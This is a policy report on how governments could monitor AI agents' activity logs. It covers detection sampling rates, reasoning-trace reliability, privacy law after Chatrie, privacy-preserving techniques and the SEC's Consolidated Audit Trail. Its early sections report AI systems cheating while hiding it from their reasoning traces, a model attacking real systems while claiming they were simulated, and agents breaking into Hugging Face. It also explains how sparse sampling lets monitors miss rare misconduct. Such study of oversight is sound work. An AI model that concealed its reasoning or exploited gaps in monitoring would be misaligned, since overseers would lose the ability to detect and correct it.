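The table uses sampling rates that Anthropic's monitors used for different kinds of internal traffic in April 2026. Anthropic sampled individual exchanges, so a long run had many chances of being selected, but the table applies the rates to whole runs.

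| Share of runs checked | 1 bad run | 10 bad runs | 100 bad runs | 1,000 bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A small sample will usually reveal a fault that affects thousands of runs, such as a model that routinely invents answers on forms, but it will probably miss a handful of serious cases. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

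Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He points out that Anthropic noticed these runs only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The objection is fair for evaluations, which Anthropic's main monitors mostly did not cover, but it is weaker evidence about how well those monitors work on the traffic they do cover.

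Reviewers can also find what the screens miss by checking a random sample of the runs that no screen flagged. This works only for fairly common kinds of misconduct. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million involved misconduct, reviewers would have to check about three million random runs and find no misconduct in any of them.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace can reveal a plan that its actions alone would not. But if developers penalise the model during training whenever its trace mentions a shortcut, it may learn either to stop taking shortcuts or to take them without mentioning them.

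In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model continued to cheat but hid this from its reasoning trace. Anyone who relied on the traces would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating less.

Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally scored models partly on their reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic estimates that this affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Benzinga story on Webull. The company has not shown how much this changed the models' reasoning traces.

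Even without such an accident, a trace may not reliably show what a model has recognised. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security test, it kept writing that they were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original trace, the model clearly did so for about 1%. Anthropic calls reading traces "useful but imperfect", but still trusts reading them and questioning the model more than its newer techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

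An investigator can give more weight to a reasoning trace that sets out a plan to deceive than to one that looks innocent, and should check both against the tool calls. Punishing developers for what their models' traces contain would give them a reason to train the incriminating text away, which they could do without making the agents behave any better. Any authority that relied on traces would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on them.

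### Where the analysis runs

Computing costs depend mainly on how much text an AI model has to read. In the central case from the previous section, agents produce 100 terabytes of text a day, or about 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a full AI review would cost $25 million a day, and the $84 million annual budget that IFP proposed for CAISI would last less than four days. If cheaper screens sent only 0.1% of runs to the model, the AI review would cost about $25,000 a day, plus the cost of the screens.

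A government could analyse its own copy of the records, which would let it link activity across companies and apply new rules to old data without the companies learning what it was looking for. It would need secure storage for two terabytes of metadata a day, or fifty times as much if it also took the text. It would also need engineers to combine the companies' formats, analysts to write and test the screens, and enough investigators to handle the alerts. The copy would raise the most serious privacy problems and would be an attractive target for hackers.

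The government could also send its queries to the companies, which would run them on their own logs and return totals or matching records. The government would need little storage and could manage with a smaller technical team, since the companies would supply the computing. However, Stein and colleagues note that mandatory requests work well only when officials know enough to ask for the right information. Officials would also need a way to check whether a company had searched all its records, perhaps by planting cases that should match. A scheme spread across several companies would be hard to find unless their records shared run numbers or other identifiers.

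An independent body could also do the analysis. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, usually on the company's premises. The research organisation METR has run two pilots. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

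Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Placing five evaluators at each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would require a team of 25, but few people have the necessary skills. The logs could stay with the company, which could also provide most of the computing. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators, but no law requires them to. The proposal focuses on internal use, so studying customers' agents would require further access.

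| Where the analysis runs | Staff | Computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own copy | Engineers, analysts and a large team of investigators | Government stores and searches 2 TB a day of metadata, or about 100 TB with text | Privacy and security of the copy |
| Inside the company, on government queries | A smaller team to write queries, test the results and investigate | Mostly the company's | Hard to confirm that the search was complete |
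| Independent body | A few experts at each company | Mostly the company's, plus trusted tools for analysis | Access depends on the company unless the law guarantees it |

A government could combine three methods: using fixed rules to search metadata it holds, querying companies when it needs to examine text, and relying on independent evaluators to test whether the companies' monitors and searches work. Officials would not have to copy and read all the text, and they would have some evidence that did not depend on a company's own account.

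All three arrangements require logs to be kept long enough to search. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, only because it had kept the transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on that scale. Business accounts' logs, which are kept for 30 days as standard, would not have lasted long enough for such a search.

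## Privacy limits on government access

Logs that include full text and cover a long period are more useful to investigators, but they also expose more about the people in them. A trading record has a few fixed fields, such as which shares someone bought, when and at what price, which can hint at the person's wealth or politics. By contrast, people tell chatbots about symptoms, debts and failing marriages in their own words, sometimes before they tell anyone else.

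Agents' logs can reveal even more. An agent that sorts an inbox also reads messages from people who have never used it. Its reasoning trace may contain guesses that the user never wrote and that may be wrong, such as that the user is probably pregnant.

### The civil-liberties case and a reply

Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, presented the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, to a House subcommittee on 4 June. Guariglia argued that Americans once owed much of their privacy to the difficulty of surveillance, since following one person took a lot of work and nobody could retrace that person's movements from the previous year. AI removes most of that difficulty. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its posts and the location of a phone during prayers. Guariglia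 also warned that officials may approve a machine's conclusions without checking them, and that secrecy then hides the mistakes.

The testimony concerned government surveillance in general and did not discuss AI companies' usage logs. The argument applies even more strongly to those logs, because a chat log may record explicitly what an analyst would otherwise have to infer. False alarms add to the intrusion. If two screens worked at the rates Anthropic reported, investigators would open about 5,000 harmless runs a day, any of which might contain someone's private information.

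Guariglia asked Congress to limit collection, require real judicial oversight and pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House approved 219 to 199 in 2024. The bill would stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Such data could include agent logs, if an app firm were willing to sell them.

A defender of government access could reply that users' privacy is already compromised, because the companies scan these records and their staff read some of them. The people a rogue agent harms are often outsiders who cannot see the log, such as the owner of a system it breaks into. Guariglia's complaint about secrecy also applies to a developer that is the only judge of its own agents' conduct.

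This reply is convincing for agents' actions on other people's systems, and for internal deployment, which exposes few customers' secrets. It is much weaker for ordinary conversations. Unlike a company, which can close an account, a government can prosecute, deport or tax the user. Officials with other duties would also soon want to use a database built to catch rogue agents.

### The Fourth Amendment after *Chatrie*

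The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has generally held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge must find probable cause before issuing one, and the warrant must describe specifically what police may search.

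For decades, the US Supreme Court treated records held by third parties as an exception to Fourth Amendment protection. It held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that telephone subscribers had none in the numbers they dialled. The court reasoned that customers had volunteered the information and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Under this "third-party doctrine", police would not need a warrant to read anything a user typed into a chatbot.

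*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a suspect's phone-location records from a wireless carrier, and the court held that acquiring seven days of them was a search. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people cannot realistically avoid creating them.

The US Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), where six justices agreed that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location data from Google. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a "geofence" warrant to make Google search its location database for phones within 150 metres. Google supplied data without names on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, then the names of three.

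The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours of data revealed too little to count, because a short time window offers little protection when officials can pick any two hours from a database that covers everyone. It also rejected the argument that users had chosen to turn the location feature on, since almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice. It held that people who do ordinary things on a phone are not sharing private information with a company in a way that gives the government free access to it.

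The decision concerns location data, but its reasoning applies more broadly. The majority compared the data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chat histories closely resemble these. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, treated the data as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it. Many chatbot users can do much the same with their histories.

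Some courts may still disagree about whether chats are private. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts *Chatrie* with a 2025 Pennsylvania ruling, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, which found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A question to a chatbot can closely resemble a search query. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, but leaves the status of search terms open.

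Agent actions are harder to classify because a single task creates several kinds of record. The table applies the existing rulings to a criminal investigation in December 2026.

| Record | Closest ruling | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A phone's location history, including any that an agent uses | *Chatrie* | Settled: acquiring it is a search |
| The text of a person's chats | *Chatrie*, on emails and documents | Police probably need a warrant, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on chatbots |
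| An agent's tool calls, with web addresses | *Chatrie* and *Kurtz* point in different directions | Unsettled |
| A bank's record of a payment the agent made | *Miller* | No constitutional protection, though banking statutes restrict access |
| The roofing firm's log of the agent's visit | None needed | The firm can volunteer it |
| A developer's log of its own internal agents | Rulings on business records | The developer can challenge an excessive demand but has few customers' interests to invoke |

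A warrant may not be enough if it covers too many people. The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have found that its second and third steps failed, because police chose whose data to examine further without going back to a judge. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since asked the Fourth Circuit to hold the warrant too broad. Cushing (2026), in *3rd party doctrine*, reports that a second federal judge in Mississippi rejected warrants for the records of every phone that had connected to particular cell towers.

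The same weakness would affect a warrant for every agent run that submitted an insurance declaration last Tuesday, but not a warrant for the runs of one account that an investigator already suspects.

A company that searches its own logs for its own purposes is not conducting a government search, but as Gorsuch noted, the Fourth Amendment does apply when a private party searches as the government's instrument. A law requiring AI companies to run an agency's queries would therefore still raise a Fourth Amendment question, even if the agency saw only the matches.

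### Inspections and standing feeds

Regulators can sometimes inspect a business without a warrant or a suspect. Justice Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* cites *New York v. Burger* (1987), which allowed warrantless inspections of "pervasively regulated" businesses, in that case a vehicle dismantler's yard. The category is small, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court refused to put hotels in it. The court also held that hotel owners must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest registers before facing a penalty. AI developers look more like hotels than vehicle dismantlers, because they need no licence and have few federal rules to follow.

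Congress can require reports about defined events. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to report large cash transactions. That case would be a good precedent for an AI law that required, for example, reports of agents that transfer more than a certain sum. A law that required a feed of all telemetry would lack a good precedent, and two lower-court cases support opposite conclusions about it.

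In 2018 New York City ordered home-rental platforms to send it monthly data on all their bookings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, finding that it was probably an unreasonable search of the platforms' own records because it demanded so much data without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Los Angeles required scooter-hire companies to send it the location of every scooter, without riders' names. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld this requirement in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), partly because riders had chosen to share their location with the companies.

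*Chatrie* weakens the argument that users chose to share their data. It also weakens the defence that the records contain no names, since Google's first batch of data had none either. *Sanchez* still offers narrower grounds, because the city wanted the data to manage scooters and each record described a single ride. A feed of agent metadata would be easiest to defend if Congress limited it to defined actions, required criminal investigators to get a warrant to see it, and required codes that did not link one person's errands over months. That last condition would make detection harder, because a regulator may need months of linked records to see a pattern.

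### The Stored Communications Act

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 for email and for companies that processed other firms' data, and it is uncertain how well the Act fits AI. The Act lets prosecutors obtain some customer records with a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", a lower standard than the probable cause they need for a warrant.

A message to a chatbot has no human recipient, so a chatbot fits better into the act's second category, the "remote computing service", than alongside email services. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public. The act protects content in that category only if the provider holds it solely to supply those services and may not access it for any other purpose. If the terms of service let a company train its models on customers' chats, a court might find that the act does not protect those chats.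 Business customers, whose contracts usually forbid training, could then have more statutory protection than people who use a free app.

Where the act does apply, it also bars a provider from voluntarily giving a government agency the content of customers' communications or records about the customers. The exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and protection of the provider's own rights or property. A voluntary feed of account-level records to the Super Intelligence Force would therefore probably be illegal without new legislation, though a feed of only aggregate data might not be.

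The act is less strict about disclosure to private recipients, and a provider may give them records that contain no content. An industry body could therefore collect agent metadata under an agreement between companies. If the government compelled companies to join or could search the collection freely, the Fourth Amendment would become relevant again.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure of AI conversations came from a private lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted OpenAI's logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would delete those chats. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic but not business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to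 save new chats ended that September.

The parties then argued about how much the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily, and that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data protected them enough.

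That reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* less than six months later, but that decision does not overturn the result, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private publishers. An agency that wanted the same 20 million chats would face objections that the publishers did not.

Removing names from free text also does not reliably hide who wrote it. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, reporters had identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chats tend to be longer and more personal than searches, and software that deletes only names and telephone numbers will leave in other details that could identify a user, such as an unusual job in a small town.

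### European limits

In Europe, a government must justify collecting personal data as well as searching it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It must also collect only the data it needs and delete or anonymise that data when it is no longer needed. A statute could authorise an AI monitoring feed, but the statute itself would have to be necessary and proportionate. Information about health, religion, politics and sexuality, which is common in ordinary chats, has extra protection.

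Purpose limitation would restrict government use of AI logs in ways that American law does not. An authority that collected logs to find agents exceeding their permissions would need a separate legal basis to pass them to the tax office, and a court could review whether that second use was proportionate.

The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against blanket data retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, though not their content, for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that even the fight against serious crime could not justify general and indiscriminate retention. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it rejected a German law even though its retention periods were only four and ten weeks. AI companies often keep business traffic for 30 days, and a law making this compulsory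 for everyone would also be open to challenge.

The case most similar to a continuous telemetry feed to government is *Privacy International* (2020). British law had let the government order telecoms companies to send bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies, and the EU Court of Justice held that EU law forbade this even for national security. But on the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court allowed governments to order companies to retain such data themselves during a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, for a limited time and under independent review.

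These cases concern telecoms law, which may not cover a company that runs a chatbot. But the court based its rulings on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter, which would also apply to an AI monitoring law. It has also held that general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. No public interest can justify such a violation, so a feed of full chat text would almost certainly breach the Charter.

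The court is more likely to accept a metadata feed. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it upheld a system under which airlines send passenger data to national authorities, who screen it automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. But it required the authorities to use criteria fixed in advance, have a person review each match, and delete after six months the data on passengers who show no sign of risk. It also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. An AI authority could meet these conditions with fixed rules applied to metadata, but probably not with a model that developed its own criteria for suspicion.

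### How the CAT lost its personal data

The version of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that the SEC approved in 2016 would have collected investors' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. The SEC says it removed these in three steps.

| Date | What the SEC allowed the self-regulatory organisations to leave out or delete |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' Social Security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
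| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of American individuals |
| 13 January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, companies and authorised traders; employers' tax numbers; customer data already stored |

The first two steps were conditional exemptions until the January 2026 order made them part of the plan. Because the coded customer IDs remain, regulators could still link the bids and the sale in the spoofing example. They would need the blue sheets only to identify C-731, which would add a delay at the end of an inquiry.

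Trade groups including SIFMA, which represents large securities firms, want the SEC to keep personal data out of the CAT permanently and destroy what it has already collected, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*. Those steps would not satisfy critics of the database itself. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2026) welcomed the end of compulsory personal data collection but wrote that the deepest concerns remained "in the realms of liberty and privacy". Coded identities make a leak less harmful, but they do not address the objection to the government recording every investor's trades without suspicion.

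*Davidson v. Gensler*, now *Davidson v. Atkins*, is a challenge to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) before a federal court in Texas. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, filed it in April 2024 for two investors and a conservative think tank, who argue that Congress never authorised the CAT and that it violates the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The SEC (2024) answered that it had long used its statutory powers to examine exchanges' audit trails and brokers' records of investors.

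In its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused to halt the system that October. It found that several of the plaintiffs' arguments had a substantial likelihood of success, including constitutional claims and a challenge over whether Congress had meant to let the SEC set up the CAT in this way, but it did not analyse each one. The judge ruled on practical grounds, because regulators had no replacement and a halt would have left them without a record of an enormous number of trades. The court also counted the plaintiffs' delay against them, because the plan had been public for years. The same reasoning may benefit an authority that builds a large monitoring system before anyone sues.

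The case has barely moved since. The SEC asked for a pause in June 2025 because its changes to the CAT might make the lawsuit pointless (Law360, *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*). The court granted two six-month pauses. The New Civil Liberties Alliance opposed a third on 22 July, arguing that the CAT is a worse violation than the search in *Chatrie* (*NCLA to Federal Court*, 2026).

A weakness in that comparison is that the *Chatrie* majority distinguished phone-location data from bank records and left *Miller* standing, and a broker's record of a trade looks more like a bank record. The plaintiffs still have a good argument about scale, because *Miller* concerned one suspect's account and the CAT covers everyone's. The SEC's proposal to run the CAT itself is open for comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If the SEC adopts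 the proposal, it could no longer point out that private bodies hold the data.

### Technical protections

Engineers can reduce what an authority learns about innocent people by replacing names with coded identities, as in the CAT. The codes preserve links between records, so an investigator loses little except time. They work well for metadata but badly for free text, because the text itself can identify a person. European law would generally still treat the coded records as personal data if the authority could demand the names behind them.

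Running queries on the companies' own logs, without moving the data, protects the privacy of everyone whose records do not match. However, it makes schemes that span more than one company harder to detect.

**Secure hardware** can help with those schemes. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read, and produce a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Several companies could send encrypted logs to such a machine, check that it was running an approved search, and let it release only the results. Investigators could not browse the logs, which is often how they discover kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to search for. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these processors.

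A **minimum group size** rule lets the authority see a total only if it covers at least, say, ten people. Suppose an agent makes three false insurance declarations at each of 40 app firms. If each firm applies the rule to its own total, they all withhold their totals and the authority learns nothing. If a secure machine adds the totals before applying the rule, the authority sees 120. Information about individuals can still leak under this rule. Someone who obtains the total for a group of 12, and then for the same group without one member, can subtract the second total from the first to find out about that member.

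**Differential privacy** prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to every answer. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the randomised method that produces the answer. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1 that factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a given person is in the data.

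For a count in which each person appears at most once, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is 1/*ε*, or 10 when *ε* = 0.1. At that scale, the probability that the noise exceeds *x* in either direction is *e*^(−*x*/10).

Suppose three agents each wiped a customer's database yesterday. The noise has a 74% chance of being larger than three in either direction. There is a 37% chance that the published figure will be zero or less, and the same chance that it would be three or more if there had been no incidents. An authority that wanted no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm would have to ignore any figure below about 23. It would then have a 6.7% chance of detecting the three incidents, only slightly higher than its 5% chance of raising an alarm when there were none.

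The table extends the calculation to larger counts and a weaker guarantee, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| True number of incidents | Chance of an alarm, *ε* = 0.1 | Chance of an alarm, *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 75% |
| 30 | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With differential privacy at *ε* = 1, analysts can often detect three incidents, but one person's presence can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7. Privacy losses also add up across counts, so a person who appears in 30 daily counts at *ε* = 0.1 has a weaker combined guarantee of *ε* = 3. If one person can contribute 20 runs to a count, the noise has to be 20 times larger to hide that person.

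The noise has little effect on trends. If 3,000 agents a day invent answers on forms, a figure published with noise of scale 10 will be within 30 (1%) of the true count 95% of the time. An authority could see whether a new model version had made the problem worse, but it could not detect just three serious incidents or learn which runs to investigate after an alarm.

The next table ranks the protections by how much they hinder the detection of individual misconduct, from least to most. The order is inferred from how each method works, not from trials on agent logs.

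| Rank | Protection | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coded identities | Time, because naming a suspect takes another request |
| 2 | Secure hardware | The freedom to browse; searches for known patterns still work across companies |
| 3 | Queries where the data sits | Most schemes spread across companies, and certainty that each search was complete |
| 4 | Minimum group sizes | Every incident in a group below the threshold, and any link to a particular run |
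| 5 | Differential privacy at *ε* = 0.1 | Counts below a few dozen, and any link to a particular run |

An authority could use different protections for different records. It could publish totals with noise added, search coded metadata for specific actions such as deletions and payments, and obtain a warrant before reading the text of a suspicious run. The homeowner's false insurance declaration would still be hard to find, because its metadata would look innocent and the authority would have no grounds for a warrant.

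## Who pays, who runs the system, and why companies object

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost several times what the SEC expected, and brokers and exchanges have argued for years over who should pay for it. A government that wanted a similar database of AI agents' actions would have to decide who pays for it and who controls its budget. It would also have to answer companies' other objections to handing over their records.

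### How the CAT's budget grew and shrank

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory organisations (SROs) that jointly own it, initially approved a 2025 budget more than four times as large. The figures below come from the SEC.

| Budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
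| 2025, as first approved | Over $248 million |
| 2025, revised in May | About $228 million |
| 2025, revised in November | About $188 million |
| 2026 | About $156 million |

The CAT's construction went over budget by even more. The highest estimate had been $65 million, but the SROs had spent $518 million by the end of 2022, according to *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025), the appeals court opinion that struck down the CAT's funding model.

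Much of the rise in running costs came from higher trading volume, since the system has to process, link and store every record. The 2016 estimate was about $3.80 per million records. The original 2025 budget, divided by the 154 trillion events of 2024, was about $1.60 per million. Each record was cheaper to handle, but there were more than ten times as many. Exchanges now want to extend their trading hours, which could raise the volume again.

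The cost cuts came largely from looser requirements. In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the rules for processing and storing options dealers' quotes, and let the operator move raw data to cheaper storage after 15 days. In September 2025 it relaxed the deadlines for linking records, the rules for reprocessing late records and the requirements for an online search tool. It approved a spending cap in March 2026. The SEC had set or approved the original requirements, so the SROs could not have made most of these savings alone.

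### How the fee works

The SROs financed construction with loans to the company that owns the CAT. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) approved a way to recover the money and pay future bills, called the Executed Share Model. Three parties to each completed trade owed equal fees: the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO involved, usually the exchange where the trade took place. If *B* is the CAT's budget for a year, *V* is the number of shares expected to trade that year and *n* is the number of shares in the trade, each party owed:

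fee = *n* × (*B* / *V*) / 3

An options contract counts as the number of shares it covers, usually 100.

If the budget is $156 million and investors trade 3.9 trillion shares, a volume invented to keep the arithmetic simple, the total fee is $0.00004 per share. A customer who buys 500 shares at $10 each, for $5,000, generates a fee of two cents, and each of the three parties owes two-thirds of a cent. The brokers can pass their part on to customers.

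Orders that never trade are free under this formula. In the spoofing example, the trader's two cancelled bids for 20,000 shares would have cost nothing, though the CAT had to store and link them. No one would pay for the billions of options quotes either, though they account for much of the system's workload. The original funding plan would have charged brokers by message traffic, which is closer to the burden they create. In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should return to that principle.

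### The ruling, the new order and the new lawsuit

The 2023 order let the SROs pass their third of the cost on to their members. Brokers would then have paid everything, even though the SEC's plan required both SROs and brokers to contribute. FINRA already gets much of its money from brokers, and the SEC calculated that brokers would pay 77% of the cost if FINRA alone passed on its share.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the order. On 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruled for them because the SEC had not justified letting the SROs pass on the full cost, and because it had relied on its 2016 economic analysis after actual costs had proved far higher. The court did not decide whether the CAT was lawful.

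The court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time to respond. In November 2025 the SROs stopped sending brokers monthly invoices and ran the system on reserves they had already collected, which Citadel objected to. CAT LLC, the company through which the SROs own the system, warned the SEC that its members might not lend it more money and that it might not be able to keep operating.

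The SEC approved a replacement on 16 March 2026. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) keeps the three equal fees, which the court had not criticised, and bars the SROs from creating a new fee that passes their share directly to members. It also stops the SROs from billing brokers after 31 March 2028, because the SEC did not want to fix a permanent funding model while reviewing the whole system.

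Despite the ban on passing on costs, an exchange can raise its other fees to recover what it spends on regulation, as long as the increase meets the usual legal tests. This is why brokers say they could end up paying for everything.

The same two challengers went back to the Eleventh Circuit within days, and on 2 April they asked it to suspend the order. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported them, calling the fees "significant, escalating, and largely uncontrolled" and arguing that brokers probably could not recover the money even if the challenge succeeded. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) also backed the challenge.

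Meanwhile, the SROs began to collect for years before 2022. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026), a May notice in the Federal Register, describes a plan to charge brokers for costs from those years. The SROs would cover their own share by writing off loans they had made to the CAT.

### Who sets the budget

Brokers owe two-thirds of the CAT's fees but have no vote on its budget. They sit on an advisory committee whose recommendations the SROs can ignore. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute authorizing joint plans like the CAT's lets only SROs vote on them.

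The SROs do not have equal influence either. Each exchange has one vote, so a company that owns several exchanges has several. FINRA, which has a single vote, complained to the SEC that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes. Some decisions require a two-thirds majority, which is 18 votes.

Suppose an upgrade would cost $10 million a year and save the exchanges $4 million on their own surveillance, with no other benefit. Exchanges that had to pay the full cost would reject it. If they paid only a third, or $3.3 million, they would come out ahead. If they could pass on that third as well, they would gain from any upgrade that saved them money. Two SEC commissioners, Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, dissented from the 2023 order partly over this problem. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, a law firm's summary of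 the ruling, notes that the original plan to share costs would have given the SROs a financial reason to keep costs down.

It is hard to say how much of the overrun came from bad incentives. Volume rose more than tenfold, and the SEC, which insisted on many of the expensive features, was not paying for them either. Making the exchanges pay for everything could instead lead to too little spending, because they would have little reason to approve a $10 million upgrade that saved investors $30 million in fraud.

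Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has already dealt with a monitoring system that was late, expensive and a possible target for hackers. He chaired the SEC from May 2017 to December 2020, while the SROs were building the CAT. The SEC (2019) proposed that the SROs publish a full implementation plan and quarterly progress reports, and send both to their most senior executives. In May 2020 it adopted rules that let the SROs recover less from brokers if the SROs missed any of four deadlines. Three months later it proposed tighter security and limits on the sensitive data the CAT collected, and the SEC (2020) quoted Clayton as calling data security "an essential pillar of the CAT".

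### The November 2026 proposal

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the SROs' control of the CAT. The proposal would rescind Rule 613, the 2012 rule that made them build it, and adopt a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, but to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

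Randall reports that the restructuring aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. If the baseline is the original 2025 budget, the 2026 budget had already cut $92 million of that.

According to Legis1, groups on both sides of the fee dispute, including SIFMA, Citadel, FINRA, Nasdaq and Cboe, told the SEC earlier in the year that they supported funding through Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe wanted all SROs to have equal access to the data. SIFMA suggested that FINRA CAT could continue to run the database under the SEC.

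If Congress funded the CAT, investors would probably still pay for it. By law, the SEC recovers its annual appropriation through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which in practice pass the fees on to their members, who pass them on to their customers. But Congress would vote on the amount, and the SEC would have to defend its expensive requirements as part of its own budget.

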